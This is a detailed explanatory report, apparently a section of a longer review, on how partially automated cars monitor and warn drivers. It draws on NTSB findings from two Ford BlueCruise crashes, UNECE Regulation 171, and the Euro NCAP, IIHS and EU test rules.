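The buffer first ran out 2.2 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 73 metres from the Honda. An alert at that point would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. A buffer would have been more useful earlier, when the driver was starting this pattern and the Honda was still far away.

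### The same drive under European rules

The car had alerted the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert meant that he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8. The NTSB added these two periods to the 4 seconds in the final recording and estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

That sum is slightly inexact, because most of the looking away that triggered the first alert happened more than 30 seconds before the impact. The records account for 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within the final 30 seconds, but they don't cover glances between the alerts, so the true total could easily be higher.

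Regulation 171 did not apply to this car, and it took effect only after the crash. Its basic limit is similar to Ford's. A system must ask the driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of visual disengagement. To count as re-engaged, the driver must look at an area relevant to driving for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. If a manufacturer used that minimum in every situation, all three of the San Antonio driver's looks at the road would count, and the system would again make no request in the final 5 seconds.

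However, UNECE also requires makers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away. It suggests requiring a longer look at the road before the driver counts as re-engaged, or telling the driver immediately to look up. Ford's timer alone would not meet this requirement, but the regulation doesn't specify how long the look must be or what else would be enough. If a maker required a full second, the driver's 0.4-second looks would no longer reset the timer, but a timer that started with the recording would reach 5 seconds only at the moment of impact. To judge whether a strategy was adequate, an authority would need the maker's chosen numbers and examples of how they apply to particular glance sequences.

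Euro NCAP gives figures for distraction. Meeting them earns a car points in a safety rating, but they have no legal force. It defines a "short distraction" as a total of 10 seconds looking away within 30 seconds. According to the NTSB, only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The driver's last three looks at the road were all much shorter than that.

On the NTSB's estimate of 14 to 20 seconds, he was well past the limit. Whether a system using this rule would have caught him in time depends on what he did while nothing was recording his gaze:

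- If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds between the first alert and the crash, his total reached 10 seconds by the time of the second alert, 8 seconds before the impact.
- If his last proper look came between the two alerts, the total would have reached 10 only in the final few seconds, or not at all.
- If he looked up for 2 seconds just after the second alert, the count at impact would have been only 4 or 5 seconds.

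Euro NCAP's separate limit of 3 to 4 seconds for a single look away would have triggered both of the driver's alerts sooner. That might have helped more than the limit on accumulated time looking away, but he had already gone back to the screen after one alert, and better detection alone does not keep a driver's eyes on the road.

The NTSB concluded that Ford's reset rule did not effectively reduce distraction, and recommended that Ford's new cars detect short glances that accumulate over a longer period. It also recognised that watching the driver's eyes as well as the steering improved on systems that relied on steering torque alone.

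### Philadelphia: looking towards the road

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. The Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimates that its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which the state presumes impairment. It concludes that she failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone.

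The monitoring data were very different from San Antonio's. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the car recorded her gaze on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. A stricter timer, a 2-second reset or an attention buffer would have made no difference in that time, because the car did not record her looking away.

The camera's saved picture suggests otherwise, showing her with both eyes open and her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators could not examine her phone, and records of calls and texts would not show whether she was reading or watching something on it.

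They therefore tested whether the system would have missed a phone in that position. In a parked Mach-E, they matched the seat, steering column and posture to the saved picture, then asked a driver to look at a phone and at markers around the windscreen. When he looked directly at the phone, the system reported that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. Without a phone, it correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments.

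A more accurate eye tracker would not solve this problem, because the phone and the road can lie along the same line of sight. To tell them apart, the system needs some evidence of the object the driver is looking at, and this camera did not cover the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A camera mounted elsewhere might cover it.

Euro NCAP expects systems competing for its advanced phone-use points to detect a phone held in several positions, including high on the wheel and in front of the windscreen, but it excludes the central part of the driver's view through the windscreen. The test may therefore not cover a phone held between the driver's eyes and the road ahead, where it hides most of what the driver needs to see.

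Detecting drunkenness is a separate problem, because a drunk driver can still look at the road. Euro NCAP awards points for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs, but a car can have a good gaze tracker without being able to detect such impairment. A maker that claims its system detects "inattentive drivers" should say whether that includes inattentive drivers who are looking at the road.

### Why not make every rule stricter?

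A system could catch more distracted drivers by alerting sooner and requiring longer looks at the road, but it would also alert more people who were driving well. In the study of Tesla commuters described earlier, drivers spent 74 per cent of their glance time on the road ahead. That leaves an average of about 8 seconds in every 30 for everything else, including mirrors and the speedometer. In ordinary driving, people would often look away from the road ahead for more than 10 seconds in 30 if nothing reset the count.

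The reset time must therefore be neither too short nor too long. A driver can easily satisfy a 0.2-second reset without seeing anything, but a very long one would penalise a driver who keeps checking the mirrors before changing lanes. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers treat driving-related glances differently from others. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers define which areas are relevant to driving and when, though the dashboard and instrument panel never count.

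*Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* gives some evidence of this trade-off. It tested four buffer-based algorithms on video of 24 drivers and found that better detection of very distracted drivers came with more false alarms. The best of the four used the car's speed as well as the location of each glance. Safe-D, a transport safety research programme, also concluded that glance location alone is not enough to determine whether a driver is attentive, and recommended using at least speed as well.

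This makes sense because in the 3 seconds a driver looks away, a car travels about 4 metres in a crawling queue and about 100 metres at the San Antonio driver's speed. BlueCruise did not adjust its alert thresholds to the surroundings in this way, even in the Philadelphia work zone.

An assessor should ask for both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, measured on the same roads with the same settings. Either figure can look excellent on its own. For example, a system that alerted constantly would detect every distracted driver, but it would also alert drivers who were paying attention.

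### Glasses, darkness and different faces

A camera also has to work for anyone who drives the car. To earn points from Euro NCAP, a system must work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in full daylight. It must also work for drivers from their late teens to the age of 80, for the full range of skin tones, and for eyes that open between 6 and 12 millimetres when the driver is alert. The eye-opening range matters because a system with a fixed threshold for "eyes closing" could wrongly classify a person with naturally narrow eyes as drowsy.

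The system must also work when the driver has clear glasses, a beard or a face mask. Euro NCAP allows very dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the wheel to stop the camera working, provided that the car tells the driver within 10 seconds that monitoring has stopped.

The requirements for glasses cover lenses that let through more than 70 per cent of the light and sunglasses that let through less than 15 per cent, but not those in between. The percentages refer to the wavelength the camera uses, often infrared, so a person cannot tell by looking whether a pair of sunglasses will be a problem. A maker would do well to test popular sunglasses across the whole range.

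An average can hide failures that affect only some drivers. If a system loses track of gaze for 1 per cent of total driving time, that could mean brief dropouts for everyone or no monitoring at all for one driver in a hundred. Evaluators therefore need to break results down by eyewear, lighting, skin tone and eye shape, and by combinations of these, such as glasses at night.

The software's behavior when it cannot detect the driver's eyes is just as important. Under UNECE's rules, partial automation may start assisting only if it can monitor the driver for disengagement. If it temporarily cannot determine where the driver is looking, it must not steer the car out of its lane. An assessor should also check that the software records missing gaze data as unknown. If it keeps the last known value, a driver who looked at the road and then put on dark sunglasses could be classed as attentive indefinitely.

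### What the car keeps

Pointing a camera at the driver's face throughout every journey raises a privacy question. Ford's in-car monitoring module saved one picture and a few seconds of gaze data when a crash or similar event triggered it, rather than keeping continuous video.

Ford also collected data remotely from some cars, including speed and eyes-off-road alerts. Drivers had to consent to sharing data before first using BlueCruise, although owners could later opt out and keep the feature. Ford removed identifying details from the data it used to evaluate the system, but the NTSB notes that Ford could still link individual vehicles to their records for an investigation.

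A car can protect privacy by processing each image on board, keeping only a label such as "windscreen" or "centre console", and deleting the picture. The labels were enough to reconstruct what the driver had done in the San Antonio case. In Philadelphia, they would have indicated that the driver was attentive, and the single saved picture was the main evidence that the driver was not. A maker that stores no images will find it harder to discover when its labels are wrong. Recording volunteers during development could provide some evidence of such errors without filming every customer.

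UNECE requires manufacturers to explain to drivers, free of charge, how the system manages privacy. The explanation should cover what data the car stores, what triggers storage, who can retrieve the data and what the driver loses by refusing.

### Trying to measure the driver's mind

Gaze cannot show what a driver has understood, so researchers are looking for other signs of mental state. Some gaze patterns may help, but only one of the four algorithms that NHTSA compared was designed to detect cognitive distraction. Other researchers measure heart rate, sweating or brain activity, which can change while a driver's outward behaviour stays the same.

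In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded several of these signals together in a driving simulator: heart-rate variability, the skin's electrical response and activity at the front of the brain. Each participant had to take over from the automation at two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash scene. They did this with no other task, while holding a conversation, and while keeping information in memory.

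The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people took over. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while crash scenes led to faster and steadier ones. The extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, and signals from the body and brain varied less consistently with the tasks.

The result counts against using a single readiness score based on the driver's physiology. A driver with a given heart rate might cope well with a stopped car and badly with a pedestrian. The result does not rule out physiological monitoring, which may be better suited to slower changes such as fatigue. But sensors that work on a volunteer in a simulator would also have to work on a driver who has just climbed stairs, drunk a coffee or had an argument.

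It is also unclear whether any of these signals would have identified the drivers in the track experiments who crashed while looking at the obstacle. A sensor would have to detect what these drivers believed about the car to distinguish them from drivers who were about to brake.

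## Warning the driver, and stopping the car when warnings fail

Detecting a lapse helps only if the driver then corrects it. In San Antonio, the driver went back to looking at a screen after two alerts. Manufacturers therefore have to decide which signal to use, when it starts, what silences it, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

### Reaching a driver who is looking elsewhere

A symbol on the instrument panel is discreet, but a driver reading a phone in their lap will not see it. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, although music can drown it out and passengers hear it too. Only the driver feels a vibration, but a driver who isn't holding the steering wheel won't feel it vibrate, so a hands-free design needs the vibration in the seat. A short pulse of braking is hard to miss and starts to slow the car. The driver behind may also have to react to it, so it suits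 a late warning better than a first reminder.

Each signal fails for some drivers, so it makes sense to combine them. The studies covered by *Evidence review exploring human factors*, from the British social research centre NatCen, recommended using sight, sound and touch together. UNECE Regulation 171 requires a request to look at the road to combine a visual signal with at least one other kind, unless the system can confirm that the driver has seen the visual one. A first request to hold the wheel may be visual only, which is reasonable for a driver who is watching the road with both hands in their lap. If the driver is also looking elsewhere, a request to look at the road is due at about the same time.

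The warning also has to tell the driver what to do. The *ADAS user attentiveness report*, a review from the University of Leeds, shows two Tesla messages, one for the driver to put hands on the wheel and the other to take over because the system has failed or reached a limit. A driver who has learned to silence the first by nudging the wheel must recognise at once that a nudge is not enough for the second.

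Another option is to change how the car reacts to danger instead of warning the driver. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025) describes a "high sensitivity mode", in which systems such as collision warning act earlier to compensate for the driver's state. If the camera misjudges an attentive driver, they may never notice this mode, whereas a false reminder would annoy them immediately. However, the mode raises the risk of unnecessary warnings or braking when another car comes close.

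### What drivers learn from repeated warnings

None of the road studies described earlier was designed to compare different warnings, so they give only incidental evidence about whether drivers get annoyed by warnings or habituate to them, responding less as a signal is repeated. The clearest evidence of either comes from Cooper and colleagues' study, in which a group of commuters silenced warnings because they found them a nuisance.

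Those drivers may have stopped taking the warnings seriously. They may also have learned how long they could look away before a warning came, and started using the warning as a timer. A louder or more varied signal might help if drivers are disregarding the warnings, but it would do little if they are using them as a timer. In that case, the maker would need to start warnings sooner or make them harder to clear.

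More urgent warnings did not clearly solve the problem in the Volvo trials either, since the last group of drivers received them and was the most distracted. But those warnings were about keeping hands on the wheel, and the trials could not isolate their effect.

Response times are also uncertain. If a warning came 5 seconds after the driver last looked at the road, and the driver took 2 seconds to act on it, a car at 130 km/h would travel about 250 metres in that time. This is a rough estimate, because the 2 seconds comes from the simulator study that the NTSB cited, in which drivers responded to a hazard rather than a warning.

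Reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road in the track experiments, but telling drivers to look ahead does not seem to correct a belief that the car will handle an obstacle by itself.

### The latest times Regulation 171 allows

The original text of Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each stage of the response. The table assumes that the driver looks away continuously and the car travels at a constant 130 km/h.

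| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | What clears the warning | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Issued an eyes-on request | Looking back at the road | 180 m |
| 8 | Made the request more intense, with sound or vibration | Looking back at the road | 290 m |
| 13 | Issued a direct control alert, an instruction to resume driving without assistance | Taking over the steering, or the steering and speed, as instructed | 470 m |
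| 18 | Begun the driver unavailability response, which brings the car to a stop | | 650 m |

Makers may start sooner, skip stages or give several warnings at once. The 5-second limit applies above 10 km/h.

As the third column shows, a driver can clear either of the first two stages by looking up, which shows only that their eyes have moved. Makers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up briefly, as described earlier. A direct control alert stays on until the driver takes over, which is better evidence that they are ready to drive, but the regulation allows 13 seconds to pass before it appears.

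Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, objects to the first limit. Mütze, the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, calls 5 seconds two and a half times what is considered safe. That implies a limit of 2 seconds, the figure NHTSA used for single glances in its older guidelines. Warning everyone after 2 seconds would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce many more warnings for drivers to get used to.

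The warning sequence for hands off the wheel is slower. The system must issue a hands-on request within 5 seconds of the driver letting go, or within 10 if it can confirm that they are still watching the road. If the driver does not take hold of the wheel, the system must add sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, and begin stopping the car no more than 10 seconds after that. Someone who watches the road but ignores every request could therefore travel hands-free for up to 30 seconds, or just over a kilometre at 130 km/h.

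These sequences respond to a particular lapse, but a sleepy driver may keep their eyes open and one hand on the wheel. So UNECE also requires a way to check on a driver who has given no input for a long time, for example by looking for signs of drowsiness.

### Locking the system out

A driver who can clear every warning with a glance has little reason to pay more attention. A lockout provides a reason by making the feature unavailable for a time. The designer must decide how many lapses in attention trigger the lockout and how long it lasts.

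Regulation 171 sets a weak minimum for locking out disengaged drivers. The manufacturer need only prevent a driver from reactivating the system once prolonged disengagement has triggered a second driver unavailability response. The first time, a driver could therefore ignore an entire warning sequence, have the car begin to stop itself, and switch the assistance back on. The lockout lasts until the end of the "start/run cycle", so a driver could end it by stopping and restarting the car.

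The minimum would also miss the drivers in the commuting study who received nearly two warnings a minute, if they responded to each one in time. A stricter maker could count warnings as well as stops and carry the lockout over to the next trip.

The argument for leniency is that a lockout withdraws assistance from a driver who has just been inattentive. A distracted driver will probably look up more once they have to steer, but one who is falling asleep may drift out of the lane. The car keeps some protection, because UNECE requires every vehicle with one of these systems to have automatic emergency braking and either lane departure warning or lane departure prevention. Still, when the camera indicates that a driver is drowsy, the driver needs advice to stop and rest as well as a lockout.

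A camera that misreads a driver's eyes could also lock out someone who was watching the road. An assessor should therefore ask how often false detections lead to lockouts, and whether they repeatedly affect the same drivers.

### Stopping when nobody responds

The driver unavailability response is for a driver who may have fainted, fallen asleep or refused to cooperate. It uses a risk mitigation function (the term in UN rules), which Mütze describes as automatically steering the vehicle to a safe stop, possibly on the hard shoulder.

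The 18-second limit is for starting this manoeuvre. If the car then braked steadily at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of emergency braking, it would take another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop from 130 km/h. By then it would have travelled roughly 800 metres since the driver last looked at the road, and would have relied on the system to deal with everything in its path.

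Where the car stops depends on its equipment. If it has a feature that proposes lane changes for the driver to confirm, or starts them itself, the stopping function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway. It should move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe. The original text of Regulation 171 does not require this of a simpler system that only keeps the car in its lane, so such a car may stop in moving traffic.

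The Ford crashes show how dangerous that can be. The Honda in San Antonio was stopped in the middle lane of three, and a driver who avoided it said neither its tail lights nor hazard lights were working, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. A car that stops itself can at least slow gradually and turn on its hazard lights. But a following driver who is also relying on partial automation may not be looking, and at motorway speed their car may not brake for a stationary vehicle.

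Stopping in a live lane can still be safer than driving on with nobody supervising, especially if the driver has collapsed. It is much harder to justify if the driver would have responded a few seconds later. Makers therefore have a reason not to start the stop too early, and a stronger reason to make the warnings before it effective. In the safety case, the maker should treat the stop as a separate hazard and estimate how often the car will stop with a capable driver on board, and where.

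### Do hands on the wheel help?

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel is the older way to keep them involved, but a driver can hold the wheel without steering. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, even for a small correction, which encourages drivers to leave the steering alone. With shared steering, the driver can move the car around a pothole while the system stays on and then returns the car to its path.

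Regulation 171 permits shared steering, provided the driver's input has priority. The force needed to override the system may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Sharing gives the driver regular practice at steering and avoids changing mode each time the driver makes a correction. It could also make it harder for the driver to feel how much of the steering the system is doing. Neither the track experiments nor the road trials described so far compared the two designs, so the case for shared steering rests mainly on this reasoning.

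The track experiment described earlier gives little support to the idea that holding the wheel makes drivers act. Reminders to hold it made no clear difference to how many drivers hit the obstacle. But the groups were small. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with hands on the wheel to 29 points more, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit or a real harm.

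The same failure occurs in hands-free cars. Mütze quotes an IIHS report that cites this track study and work by Schneider and colleagues (2022) on hands-free automation. In both, drivers who trusted the system too much could see a hazard developing and still fail to intervene. The newer simulator study described earlier found that drivers acted later with hands-off automation than when driving themselves, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of having hands free from the effect of the automation.

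Holding the wheel may help in other ways. A driver with a hand already on the wheel does not have to reach for it, and at 130 km/h the car travels 18 metres every half-second. The time saved matters most if the steering assistance drops out in a bend. Holding the wheel also makes it harder to type on a phone with both thumbs. These are good reasons to prefer hands-on designs where steering may fail suddenly, but they do not show that a driver holding the wheel understands what the car is about to do.

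### Which amendments are in force

UNECE's original text of Regulation 171 left numbered paragraphs empty for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the system initiates, such as pulling out to overtake without the driver's approval. Amendments have since filled them in. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Version | Status | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since 22 September 2024 | Assistance with hands on the wheel; the driver orders or confirms each manoeuvre |
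| 01 series of amendments | In force since 26 September 2025 | On motorways, either hands-free driving or system-initiated lane changes with hands on the wheel |
| 02 series of amendments | Adopted in June 2026, probably in force from 28 January 2027 | On motorways and similar roads, both together; on other roads, system-initiated manoeuvres with hands on the wheel |
| Second supplement to the 01 series | Draft, sent to a vote in November 2026 | Hands-free driving on some roads that are not motorways |

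The date for the 01 series is firm because no country applying the regulation objected within six months, which made the amendments binding (United Nations, 2025). According to Mütze, the EU had already granted Ford and BMW exemptions in 2024 that allowed hands-free driving in some cars.

The restriction to motorways reflected doubts among governments. According to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025), representatives of the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK questioned the safety of both features and wanted more data before resuming talks on combining them.

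A year later, the working party, known as GRVA, approved the combination. The countries that apply UN vehicle regulations then adopted it through their administrative committee, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The site's status list of 17 November gives 28 January 2027 as the likely starting date for most adopted amendments not yet in force. The 02 series also revises the monitoring and warning requirements, so an assessor needs to know which version a car was approved under before applying the times in the earlier table. Cars with older approvals will remain on sale for some time, because a late change recorded on the site sets 1 September 2029 as the date for refusing certain approvals.

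The draft supplement concerns "highway-like roads". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), these must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. The important difference from a motorway is that cyclists and pedestrians may use them.

Before allowing hands-free driving there, at up to 130 km/h, the system would have to verify the type of road over at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It would also have to ask the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before the suitable road ended, or about 250 metres at 130 km/h. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate that the system operates safely around cyclists. Even if the November vote went in favour, the supplement would take effect only after another six-month period for objections.

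### The dispute over hands-free driving

Before Regulation 171 existed, carmakers were already asking for hands-off systems, system-initiated manoeuvres and operation in more places, among other features (Bocharov, 2021). Their safety argument was that continuous assistance reduces the driver's workload and encourages habits such as keeping a proper distance from the car ahead. Bocharov names speeding, short following distances and driver disengagement among the main contributors to crashes, so a system that reduces the first two but increases disengagement could leave the roads no safer.

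BMW was the first carmaker in Germany to obtain approval under Regulation 171, according to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* (2025). Its Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they stay alert. In the accompanying press release, development chief Mihiar Ayoubi defends the design by saying that "the driver remains involved" and can control the car at all times. Ford likewise told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WTOP, that its system does not replace the driver and monitors whether they are paying attention. But engineering professor Missy Cummings said in the same story that people who may take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

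ETSC shares that worry. Its *Briefing* (2026) also objects that the 02 series lets the car choose a manoeuvre while the driver remains legally responsible for the result. At a roundabout or pedestrian crossing, a driver who did not expect the manoeuvre may have almost no time to stop it. ETSC has called for assistance systems to require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and to change lanes only with the driver's explicit consent (*Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems*).

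The objection to system-initiated manoeuvres seems stronger than the objection to free hands alone, because an unexpected turn across a pedestrian crossing leaves even an attentive driver less time to react. The experiments described here do not settle whether free hands make drivers less attentive, but they also give no reason to assume that monitoring the driver's eyes is an adequate substitute for keeping hands on the wheel.

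Norway's objection overlaps with ETSC's. When GRVA debated the 02 series in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the earlier versions before they were expanded, and Norway raised a similar question. In the excerpts published with GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. GRVA's chair also replied, saying that the regulation was expected to improve safety and inviting all delegations to send data.

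The first reply explains why the amendments keep coming, but not whether the original safeguards work. ETSC knew of no data showing that they do. The 02 series should produce some data, because it requires makers to report safety-critical events to approval authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. Beyond such reporting, ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls for an EU agency that would investigate crashes independently, as US authorities can.

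ETSC would prefer makers to focus on conditional automation. Mütze points out that such systems can offer the same comfort without requiring the driver to supervise, but they have so far covered much less driving. In January 2025, ETSC reported that the leading example, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, was available on two expensive models and would soon work at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, well below the 130 km/h of BMW's hands-free assistant. For now, a ban on hands-free assistance would therefore leave most drivers with hands-on assistance or none. Finding out whether that would prevent crashes requires a larger comparison of hands-on and hands-free driving than the track experiment, which had 30 drivers in each group, too few to detect a difference.

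## Testing the monitoring and the warnings

A carmaker may claim that its car detects an inattentive driver and brings their attention back to the road. Testers usually check this by having a test driver act inattentive on cue and measuring how soon the car responds. The test is quick, and a laboratory can run it the same way on every car, but the test driver already knows what the warning means and how to respond.

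### One test from start to finish

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), revised in July, describes how laboratories should run these tests. The maker declares how long a driver can look away before the car gives a warning, and may choose any time from 3 to 4 seconds.

1. At least two months before testing, the maker sends Euro NCAP a dossier on the system. Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the places where the maker claims the car can detect a driver looking. For this run, the driver will look at the central touchscreen by moving only their eyes. They will also wear a face mask, drawn from a set that includes a cap, a brimless hat and very dark sunglasses.
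2. The laboratory fits cameras that record at least 25 frames a second, and equipment that logs the car's speed and its warnings.
3. The driver drives attentively for a minute so that the system can find their face. They check that monitoring is on by default, that one quick push of a button cannot turn it off, and that they cannot adjust its sensitivity.
4. On a straight, dry track, the driver holds a steady 60 km/h and watches the road for 4 seconds. Any speed from 20 to 80 km/h is allowed.
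5. The driver's eyes move to the touchscreen within 0.16 seconds, or four frames of video, while their head stays almost still.
6. The driver keeps looking at the screen until the car warns them, for up to 5 seconds.
7. The laboratory compares the time of the warning with the declared time. The tolerance is 0.2 seconds, so a warning later than 3.7 seconds fails.

The tolerance is five frames of video, so an analyst who misjudges the start of a glance by two frames has used up nearly half of it.

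The test ends with the warning. The driver then looks back at the road because the script tells them to, so the test does not measure whether an ordinary driver would.

Euro NCAP sets no number of repeats for warning tests, but it does for tests of whether the car brakes or warns of a collision earlier when the driver is distracted. If a car fails one of these tests and the manufacturer makes a convincing case for a retest, the laboratory repeats the test twice at the manufacturer's expense, and the car must pass both times.

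With so few runs, the result depends partly on luck. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests that a system should detect about 80 per cent of long looks at a touchscreen. If its misses were random, a system with that detection rate would pass three checks in a row only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If misses instead cluster around certain drivers, as described earlier, a car could pass every check with one test driver and still fail for many customers.

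For repeated short glances, the laboratory follows the maker's detection rule. The test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than the time the maker says will reset the count, and the warning may come up to 2 seconds early or late. This test can confirm that the rule works as declared, but Euro NCAP has to read the dossier critically to catch a bad rule, such as the 0.2-second reset in the San Antonio crash.

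### What earns the points

Drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points in Euro NCAP's ratings, according to Auto Express. Since January 2026, driver monitoring has been worth 25. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives another 5 points for the design of ordinary controls and divides the 25 points for monitoring as follows.

| Driver's state | Points | What the test driver does |
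|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 5 | Looks away once, for up to 5 seconds |
| Short distraction | 5 | Keeps glancing away and back |
| Phone use | 5 | Keeps glancing at a phone, for example in their lap |
| Impairment by drowsiness, alcohol or drugs | 4 | Usually nothing; Euro NCAP relies on the dossier but may investigate |
| Microsleep and sleep | 4 | Closes their eyes for up to 4 or 7 seconds |
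| Unresponsive driver | 2 | Closes their eyes for at least 13 seconds, or looks at their lap for at least 14, until the car has finished responding |

Warnings account for only 7.5 of the 25 points. The other 17.5 are for changes in how the car behaves, such as the high sensitivity mode described earlier, which must act at least 0.2 seconds sooner for a distracted driver. At 60 km/h, this gains only about 3 metres, but the benefit does not depend on the driver learning anything.

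Euro NCAP also lets a car that has both kinds of response suppress distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. This limits annoyance, but a car with a high score may not keep warning a distracted driver.

The score is also easy to misread for a partly automated car, because the test driver normally steers. The laboratory may use simple cruise control to hold the speed, but not the combination of adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* grades that combination separately on driver monitoring, how clearly the system shows its status, and how well it shares control with the driver. A car with this combination must score at least 50 per cent there for both monitoring and shared control before it can earn any of the 25 points.

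Results from early 2026 may not be comparable with later ones, because the previous version of the test procedure, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), did not state the timing tolerances and used accessories only to repeat some of the tests.

### Testing with the automation on

IIHS tests the safeguards of partial automation while the system is driving, using the procedure in its *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024). Cars.com lists seven rated categories: driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, safety features, and three that cover keeping the driver involved in lane changes, in restarting adaptive cruise control, and in steering alongside the system.

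In the reminder test, the driver looks away from the road and holds a foam block in both hands. The car should respond with two kinds of alert, such as sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or start an emergency procedure to slow down. Testers also cover the camera or the driver's face. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that BMW's system did not react to this, and that the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

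Of the first 14 systems it rated, IIHS found one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). IIHS weights the seven categories, so good ratings in several may not be enough for a good overall rating. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 was rated good in four categories but poor overall.

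These results are old. In January 2026, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* still listed Tesla software from 2023 and the first version of the protocol, with no sign of a second round of testing. Current models may behave differently from the ones IIHS tested.

Both Ford systems met all the reminder requirements in results that IIHS published in March 2024, within weeks of the San Antonio crash. Ford's timer resets when the driver briefly looks up. A test driver who keeps looking away never triggers that reset, so the test cannot expose the flaw.

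### What European law tests

European law requires new cars to have a distraction warning whether or not they offer automation. The rule has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to the Czech news report *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače* (Centrum.cz). In *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, Shu (2026) describes direct driver monitoring as now standard in one of the world's largest car markets.

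The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in conditions that make monitoring harder, if the manufacturer has declared them.

"Down" here means more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, excluding the windows and a margin around them. A driver staring out of a side window or at a phone held up against the windscreen may therefore never trigger the warning. There is also no limit on repeated short glances. A brief look up should not reset the count, but manufacturers choose how long a look must last to reset it, and the minimum is only 50 milliseconds.

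For the approval test, the driver looks at points in up to 14 zones, including the knees, glove box, gear shifter and infotainment display. The manufacturer proposes the exact points. One test driver is enough, and by default that person has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The test may simulate driving conditions. The approval test shows that the system works in easy conditions, whereas Euro NCAP uses randomly chosen accessories to test it in harder ones.

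*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers systems that infer drowsiness from how a person drives. The European Commission concluded that neither scripted tests nor a programmable machine could fully test these systems, so manufacturers must use data from at least ten people who actually became drowsy. The car should warn them by the time they reach level 8 on a nine-point scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". During tests on real roads, a safety backup must be ready to intervene, such as a second driver with their own pedals.

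Ten people is a small sample. If each had one drowsy episode and the system detected eight of the ten, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. These systems also rely mainly on steering and lane position, so they are of little use during partial automation, when the vehicle does the steering.

The UN has now adopted both sets of rules in similar form, as Regulation 182 on drowsiness warnings and Regulation 183 on distraction warnings. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to supporting them. Each passed in March 2026 by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' page *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. The main benefit is that countries applying a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals.

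It is less clear whether both regulations are in force. A June status list, GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026), gave 20 October 2026 as the expected date for four new regulations to enter into force, but the March session had adopted five, and the list did not show which one was the exception. An assessor should check the UN's treaty notices before relying on either regulation.

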